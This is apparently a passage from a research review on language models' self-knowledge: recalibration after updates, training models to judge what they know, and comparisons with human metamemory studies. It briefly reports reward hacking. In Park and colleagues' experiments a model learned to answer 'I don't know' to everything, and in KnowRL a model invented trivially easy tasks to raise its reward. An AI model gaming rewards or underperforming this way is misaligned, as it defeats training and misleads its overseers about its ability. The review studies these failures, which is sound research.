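The table shows how far Llama-3 8B's coverage had fallen by the end of a varied series of tasks under different ways of resetting the threshold.

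| After each update | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 points |
| One threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| Rescale the probabilities for each task | 11.4 points |
| One threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| A threshold for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 points |
| A threshold for each task, from 1,000 new examples | 1.1 points |

A shared threshold does worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average across tasks. Coverage could be 98% on an easy task and 82% on a hard one. Separate thresholds avoid this, but the system must identify which task each question belongs to, which is easy in a benchmark but harder with real users. With only 50 examples per task, the loss was 4.8 points.

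Calibration replay leaves the model's discrimination unchanged. Shihab and colleagues don't report how many answers the sets had to include, and they tested the method mainly on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. In one table, they report that the method reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.9, but moving the threshold can't have caused this because it doesn't change the model. In another table, the loss is 8 points with the method in use.

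### Selecting weights that judge well

Park and colleagues aim for a more general ability that might carry over to facts outside the judgment training. They ask for the answer and the judgment in separate conversations, as in their tests of proprietary models. Because no single pass through the network produces both replies, they use an evolution strategy instead of calculating how each weight should change. The strategy tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that work.

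In each round, they make 32 copies of the model and add a different set of small random numbers, εᵢ, to the weights of each. Every copy answers 256 pairs of questions and gets a total reward. They rescale the rewards to have an average of zero, so that a better-than-average copy has a positive score Fᵢ and a worse one a negative score. The new weights are

θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/32) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where α sets the size of the step. The random changes from successful copies therefore count in favour, and those from unsuccessful copies count against. After 750 rounds, the copies have produced about 12 million replies.

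The reward for each pair is one point for a correct answer plus one for a judgment that matches the outcome.

| | Says "I know" | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a chance p of being right, "I know" scores 2p on average and "I don't know" always scores 1, so "I know" scores higher on average when p is above one half. A correct answer also always allows a higher total score than a wrong one.

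Without the point for correctness, a model can most easily make its judgments match outcomes by failing every question and predicting that it will fail. When Park and colleagues rewarded agreement alone, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With smaller steps, the same reward produced a d′ of 0.65, but accuracy fell from 43% to 36%. Rewarding only correct answers left d′ at 0.24. The combined reward raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

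These results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the combined reward, the version with 3 billion weights reached a d′ of 1.02, and the version with 7 billion reached 0.94. The improvement also appeared on three other sets of factual questions, and when the model could reply "I don't know". On science questions that require reasoning, the two smaller models gained only 0.14 each, but the 7-billion model rose from 0.19 to 0.53.

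Training a model to decline is not a substitute. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, an existing method for this, to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model did very well on R-Tuning's own measure, but its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, slightly worse than guessing.

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, can also train on paired questions, although Park and colleagues present separate conversations as a basic obstacle to ordinary methods. GRPO raised d′ to 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.87 in the 3-billion-parameter one, but used more than four times as much computing as the evolution strategy.

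### The test with fictional facts

This training also produced the earlier result on newly learned facts. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about fictional events, then trained its judgment only on ordinary trivia. The table shows the effect of each step.

| Stage | Accuracy on fictional questions | Agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 76.2% | 0.23 |
| After learning the facts | 51.6% | 53.9% | 0.20 |
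| After judgment training on trivia | 51.1% | 49.0% | 0.65 |

The rise from 0.20 to 0.65 suggests that a judge can work on facts it never trained on, but familiarity could explain part of the rise. Because the events were invented, the model can't have become familiar with them in pretraining, but it could have become familiar with them during the training that taught it the facts.

One could separate the two explanations by exposing the model to some of the fictional names without teaching it the answers, much as Reder and Ritter showed people parts of arithmetic problems. If the judgment follows knowledge, the model should still say "no" when asked whether it knows those answers.

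The agreement figures raise a more serious problem. The trained model answers 51.1% of the questions correctly, so if it always replied "no" when asked whether it knew the answer, its replies would agree with the outcome 48.9% of the time. Its actual agreement was 48.97%. At that level, d′ can be positive only if the model replied "yes" for no more than about 3% of the questions it answered correctly, and a d′ of 0.65 requires a share closer to one or two in a thousand. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the result depends on a handful of "yes" replies, and the model replied "no" for nearly everything it had just learned.

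The test also provides limited evidence about updates, because the model learned the facts before its judgment training and nothing afterwards. It therefore tests whether the newly trained judgment extends to existing knowledge of another subject. To show that the judgment keeps pace with learning, researchers would have to teach the model more facts after the judgment training and test it again without retraining its judgment.

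### Rewarding consistency without correct answers

All the methods so far need questions with known answers. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, try to do almost entirely without them. The model invents tasks that it considers either feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of these judgments that match the majority:

r = (number of judgments that agree with the majority) / 8

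Six votes for "feasible" and two for "infeasible" give a reward of 0.75. Reinforcement learning then favours tasks and judgments on which the model is consistent. The only human input is a set of 100 examples that graduate students helped to check. The model soon learned to raise its reward without improving, for example by inventing trivially easy tasks or ones that mention images, which a text model obviously can't produce. Kale and Dhami therefore filter out such tasks, along with near-duplicates and garbled ones.

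After 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's later verdict on a task it had invented matched its original verdict 43.1% of the time, up from 33.6%. The paper describes this increase of 9.5 percentage points as a 28% gain, relative to the starting value. On SelfAware, an outside test that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer, the model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. Qwen2.5-7B improved by similar amounts.

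A model's judgments can be consistent but wrong. A model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum reward. After an update, a judge that relied on familiar names would keep answering "yes" when asked whether the model knows a forgotten fact, and this reward would reinforce the error. Fu and colleagues later found that their trained judge gave higher scores to questions on which the model repeated the same wrong answer.

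The published settings raise another question because they list a temperature of zero for the eight judgments, meaning the model always picks its most probable next token. Eight judgments of the same task should then be nearly identical, and the reward would be close to 1 for almost every task.

The method also measures more than whether a model knows a fact. One task Qwen called infeasible was extracting social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model may decline that task because of its safety training, whether or not it could do it. Kale and Dhami didn't test their method across a knowledge update. The method needs few labels, so it would be easy to repeat after an update, but there is no evidence yet that repeating it would make the judge's answers reflect the change.

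### Setting the probabilities for one question at a time

Knowledge editing usually gives the model a single right answer without specifying how probable it should be. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) let a person supply several answers with a probability for each. For example, when asked to name something people take to the beach, 60% of people might say a towel, 30% sunscreen and 10% a book. The edit then trains the model to give those answers with those probabilities.

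The method, SoftEdit, leaves the original weights unchanged. For every edited question, it stores a small change to the network's last layer that affects only the tokens in the listed answers. When a new question arrives, the system looks for the most similar stored one. If a small language model confirms that the new question is a paraphrase, the system applies the stored change while the model answers. SoftEdit trains each change to match the given probabilities, to keep them steady when the wording varies, and to let them shift when the question calls for different ones.

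Qiu and colleagues tested this on 8,326 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong. On a scale where 1 means the model's probabilities match people's exactly, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.95 on the edited questions and to 0.72 on reworded ones. But the model kept its original answer to only 76% of unrelated questions. In a test that applied edits one at a time, SoftEdit remained stable over thousands of them, while methods that change the shared weights broke down after a few hundred.

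This kind of calibration differs from self-knowledge because the probabilities describe how often people give each answer, and a person has to provide them. They could be right even for a question the model knows nothing about. A later update to the model may also make the stored changes unsuitable, because each was trained to work with the network's activity at the time. Qiu and colleagues tested sequences of their own edits, but not a separate knowledge update.

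### Weighing the costs

| Method | Labels needed after an update | Training needed after an update | Tested across successive updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge (Fu and colleagues) | None | None | Yes, three |
| Retrained judge (Fu and colleagues) | Right/wrong marks for every saved version | A new judge | Yes, three |
| Calibration replay (Shihab and colleagues) | None beyond the 200 stored examples per task | None | Yes, on classification tasks |
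| Evolution strategy (Park and colleagues) | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| KnowRL (Kale and Dhami) | None beyond 100 initial examples | Repeated reinforcement learning | No |
| SoftEdit (Qiu and colleagues) | Answer probabilities for every edited question | A small change per question | Only for its own edits |

Labels for retraining a judge may be easier to get than they seem. An update that teaches facts already comes with the right answers, and Fu and colleagues use a larger language model to grade the responses. But those answers cover only what the developer meant to change. To teach a judge about forgetting, the developer would also need questions with known answers from outside the update, and would have to test the model on them after each update.

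Retraining also takes substantial computing. Correcting the model's own answers requires sampling 160,000 responses to 5,000 questions before any judge is trained. The evolution strategy took nearly four hours on two high-end processors for a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and a developer might have to repeat it after every update.

Retraining can also destroy what the model has just learned. When Park and colleagues applied GRPO and another standard form of reinforcement learning to the model that had learned the fictional facts, its accuracy on them dropped almost to zero before its judgment measurably improved. The evolution strategy avoided this, but it still changes weights throughout the network, including ones that produce answers. A separate adapter is safer in principle because a developer can switch it off while the model answers. Fu and colleagues left their adapter on, and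 it changed the accuracy it was meant to predict.

Since a frozen judge can keep most of its ranking through several updates, a developer could check it first and retrain it only when necessary. A small check would show when to move the cut-off, but detecting that the judge's ranking has begun to worsen would take a much larger one. If the model gets about 68 of 200 test questions wrong, the illusion rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so a rise from 46% to 75% would be obvious. The AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the frozen judge's fall from 0.798 to 0.754 could easily be due to chance.

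## Do models misjudge their memory in the ways people do?

The experiments on people suggest several ways a language model might misjudge what it knows. The table lists them as predictions, with the evidence so far on each. "Partly supported" means a prediction holds for some models, measures or tasks but not others.

| Prediction from research on people | Evidence from models | Status |
|---|---|---|
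| After an edit, confidence is higher for familiar subjects, even when the edit failed | No direct comparison | Untested |
| Consistent wrong answers get high confidence | Scores rose with consistency in one trained model | Supported |
| Judgments lag behind learning | Judgments got worse, but in both directions | Partly supported |
| Judgments lag behind forgetting | Confidence follows losses less well than gains | Partly supported |
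| Models expect further training to change little | No one has asked them to predict this | Untested |
| Attempting an answer first improves the judgment of that answer | Usually true, with clear exceptions | Partly supported |
| Completing a task improves the estimate of the total score | True in three of ten tests | Mostly contradicted |

### Familiar subjects and consistent errors

Suppose a developer edits 200 facts about famous people and 200 about obscure ones, and half of the edits in each group fail. A model that relies on familiarity should be more confident about the failed edits for famous people than about those for obscure people. No known study has made this comparison. Wang and colleagues cite the finding by Hasegawa and colleagues that editing makes models underconfident, but that finding concerns the probability of the new answer, averaged over all subjects. It is compatible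 with the prediction, because average confidence could fall after editing and still be higher for famous people than for obscure ones.

The evidence on consistent errors comes mainly from the judge trained by Fu and colleagues, which gave its highest scores to questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) seems to add support. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from newer models into three types, and the models had been most confident about the fabricated facts, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. However, the annotators' instructions defined this type as cases where the model "confidently generated fabricated facts" and put hedged answers in another category, so the definition could account for some of the difference.

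### Lagging behind learning and forgetting

The stability bias concerns predictions about the future, so testing a model for it would mean asking which questions it will be able to answer after further training. Existing experiments instead test whether a model's judgment of what it knows reflects training it has already completed.

Answer training made omissions more common in four of the seven models that Fu and colleagues tested, but it also made illusions more common in four. The training disrupted the models' judgments but didn't consistently leave them too low, as it would have if the judgments had simply stayed the same while the models learned.

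People who rely on an old test result to judge what they know are underconfident after further study. The nearest equivalent in models is the judge that Fu and colleagues froze after the first of three updates. It was overconfident instead, producing many more illusions after the later updates.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the consistency of a model's answers tracked what it had learned better than what it had forgotten. People underestimate both learning and forgetting, so by this measure models resemble people more in how they misjudge forgetting than in how they misjudge learning.

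### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. In the first two, participants made all their predictions about future events before estimating their total score. On American football games, 502 people were right 60.6% of the time and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 66.4% of the time and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard was right 56.7% of the time and estimated 65.7%. On nine Oscar categories, 106 people got 3.65 right on average and estimated 4.29. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 5.20 right and estimated 5.83, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average score and average estimate were both 6.13.

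The other three studies come closer to testing self-knowledge. Participants identified 20 sketches or answered either 22 difficult trivia questions or 30 questions about an unnamed university using data that was not online. They estimated their total score after a few practice questions and again at the end, without learning how they had done in between. The sketch study had 164 people, and the other two had 110 each. The researchers ran each chatbot 30 times on the sketches and 100 times on each quiz. The error in the last column is the average distance between a participant's estimate and their actual score.

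| Task and participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 → 2.36 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 → 3.67 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 → 13.47 |
| Trivia: people | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 → 3.72 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 → 3.42 |
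| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 → 1.44 |
| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
| University: people | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| University: ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| University: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| University: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
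| University: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then raised its estimate of its own score from 10 to 14. The chatbots' estimates became more accurate in only three of ten cases, all involving Claude models.

People did better, but they clearly improved only on the sketches. Their improvement on the university quiz fell short of the usual standard for significance, and they did not improve on trivia. Haiku improved in both of its studies, by 0.43 and 0.34 questions, not much less than people's 0.59 on the sketches and 0.56 on the university quiz. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's announcement of the study for Carnegie Mellon University, makes the difference seem clearer than it was by reporting that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

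Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots lack mnemonic cues, such as a sense of how hard a question felt, but the chatbots' ratings of individual answers complicate this explanation. Confidence ratings given after each sketch separated right guesses from wrong ones about equally well for people (an AUROC of 0.79), ChatGPT-4 (0.76) and Gemini (0.74). The chatbots' ratings therefore contained useful information that their estimates of the total did not reflect. On the two quizzes, neither people's nor chatbots' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

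### Tests on newer models

All the models in those studies are now old. Kale tested two more recent ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though newer versions have since replaced these too. Each model estimated its chance of solving a question, then answered it in a separate step. Finally, it saw the question and its answer together and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Kale calls this last rating a judgment of learning, but it is confidence in an answer already given, not a prediction of later memory.

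The questions were 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems, 400 logic puzzles and 201 questions in Marathi about local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The table shows each measure before and after answering.

| Questions | GPT-5.4: ECE | GPT-5.4: AUROC | Sonnet 4.6: ECE | Sonnet 4.6: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
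| Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |
| Local facts | 0.421 → 0.287 | 0.521 → 0.579 | 0.378 → 0.255 | 0.558 → 0.616 |

Discrimination improved in seven of the eight cases, but most of the gains are small compared with the margins of error (about ±0.05 on the three English sets). Sonnet's gain on mathematics is the clear exception. On trivia, the English task closest to a test of memory, answering first raised AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.05. On logic puzzles, Sonnet's judgments got worse on both measures. Kale also limited each reply to 450 tokens, which could have cut off the working on harder problems.

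Other results suggest that attempting an answer doesn't always help. *Metacognition in LLMs*, the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes evidence that long reasoning can make models more accurate but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested asking for confidence first and for the answer separately, which reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions. Fu and colleagues found that a model's yes/no score on mathematics problems moved closer to 0 or 1 as the model wrote more of its solution, but greater certainty does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

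Kale didn't ask for estimates of a total score, so these results don't show whether newer models still make the error that Cash and colleagues found.

### Predicting what people will remember

*Judgment of Learning* (Huff and Ulakci, 2024) compared people with three older models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The study used 45 sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each came after a sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or didn't ("Bill likes to play golf").

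In the experiment, 78 people each read 22 pairs of sentences and rated, from 1 to 10, how memorable the second sentence was. They then saw 44 sentences, half of them new, and indicated which they recognised. The researchers collected 100 ratings of every pair from each model and tested whether the ratings predicted which sentences people would recognise. The table shows how strongly recognition rose with the ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

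| Who rated the sentences | After a fitting sentence | After an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

Only people's ratings reliably predicted recognition. Huff and Ulakci conclude that item-by-item monitoring of this kind is uniquely human, but the models' intervals are too wide to justify that. Each includes the value for people in the same column, so the models might predict recognition as well as people do, or not at all.

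More importantly, the experiment tested only people's memory, though Liu and colleagues describe it as a study of how models predict "their own future memory performance". The participants predicted their own recognition and could take into account how carefully they had read a sentence, while the models predicted the recognition of people they knew nothing about. A fairer comparison would have one group of people predict how well another group would recognize the sentences. Koriat did something similar when he swapped students' predictions, and after practice another student's predictions were much less accurate than a student's own.

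To test a model's judgment of learning, researchers could show it new facts, ask which ones it will recall after training on them, and then train and test it. They would have to remove the facts from the conversation before the test, or the model could read the answers there.

### Similar results, different causes

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review what people and models have in common. Both tend to be overconfident, both can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones to a similar degree, and both can improve with training. Koriat (2012) proposed that people's confidence comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind, which resembles measuring a model's confidence by how consistent its answers are. Models also match people fairly well in the probabilities they attach to words such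 as "likely".

The review also describes differences between models and people. Psychologists generally think human confidence depends on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental state that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest a model may not form one unless prompted. Kumaran and colleagues have since found signs that a model does evaluate its answer before anyone asks for a rating, though this evaluation accounts for only part of its stated confidence. Models also have more trouble than people separating their own beliefs from a speaker's when interpreting uncertain statements.

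Overconfidence is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because any judgment that responds too little to difficulty will produce it. Suppose confidence depends on the true chance of success, p, by

confidence = 0.35 + 0.5p

Confidence is 55% on questions with a 40% chance of success, which is too high, and 80% on questions with a 90% chance, which is too low. A person and a model could both show this pattern for unrelated reasons, and a test with mostly hard questions would make both look overconfident.

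Training can also make models overconfident for reasons unrelated to memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that GPT-4's calibration got worse after training on human feedback because reward models, the networks that score answers during such training, tend to give higher scores to confident replies.

A closer test is whether people and models are overconfident about the same questions. On the sketches, Cash and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between people and ChatGPT-4. The correlations between people and the four models were close to zero on trivia and between 0.51 and 0.67 on the university quiz. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society interview about the study, Oppenheimer acknowledges that the researchers don't entirely agree on whether people and models use the same processes.

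### Where the comparison with human memory may fail

A model usually has no record of having learned a fact or of how it did on earlier tests. People's underconfidence with practice seems to come largely from remembering the last test, so a model without such a record can't be underconfident for the same reason. Within a single conversation, models have a record. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), most models correctly identified all or nearly all of the word pairs they had completed themselves rather than been given. But this record disappears when the conversation ends, unless a developer stores it or trains the model on it.

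A model's reports about itself also come partly from human text. Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be repeating the kinds of confidence judgments people express in the training data. Blandfort and Pawar point out that nothing in ordinary training selects for an accurate self-description, although models might still acquire one through training on their own behaviour. These concerns apply most strongly to stated confidence. Token probabilities are harder to explain as copied self-description, and Steyvers and Peters report that they usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

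Time also affects people and models differently. Koriat and colleagues' students predicted that they would recall as much on a test in a week as on an immediate one, which was wrong because they would forget in the meantime. A model that made the same prediction would be right if nobody changed its weights, although some of its answers might become outdated. For a model, the equivalent of a longer delay is more training, especially on material that interferes with the old facts. To test fairly whether models underestimate forgetting, researchers would therefore have to tell them what training to expect.

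### The case for a functional comparison

One can reply that the comparison requires only that a cue, what the system knows, and its judgment be related as they are in people, even if the mechanism differs and the system has no experience of knowing. Two experiments can test for this relationship. In one, researchers strengthen the cue without changing what the system knows, and the judgment should rise. In the other, they change what the system knows but not the cue, and the judgment should stay the same.

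In both people and models, changing the cue can raise the sense of knowing without improving knowledge. Reder and Ritter's participants felt they knew the answers to arithmetic problems whose parts they had seen before. Fu and colleagues' judge gave higher scores when false but relevant sentences came before a question, although accuracy didn't rise. Improving knowledge can also leave the sense of knowing unchanged, at least in people. Participants' feeling of knowing didn't rise when Schwartz and Metcalfe improved their memory for the answers. Updates change what a model knows, but researchers have rarely checked whether the cue stayed the same.

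This reply answers the objection that models have no feelings, but it doesn't show that the relation arises in ordinary models. Judgment training may have created the sensitivity to cues that Fu and colleagues found. They use "feeling of knowing" to refer only to the function and don't claim to have found a human-like mechanism.

The right remedy also depends on the cause. Waiting a few minutes makes people's predictions more accurate, but it doesn't change a model's weights or remove an earlier answer from its context. A developer would have to ask again in a new conversation.
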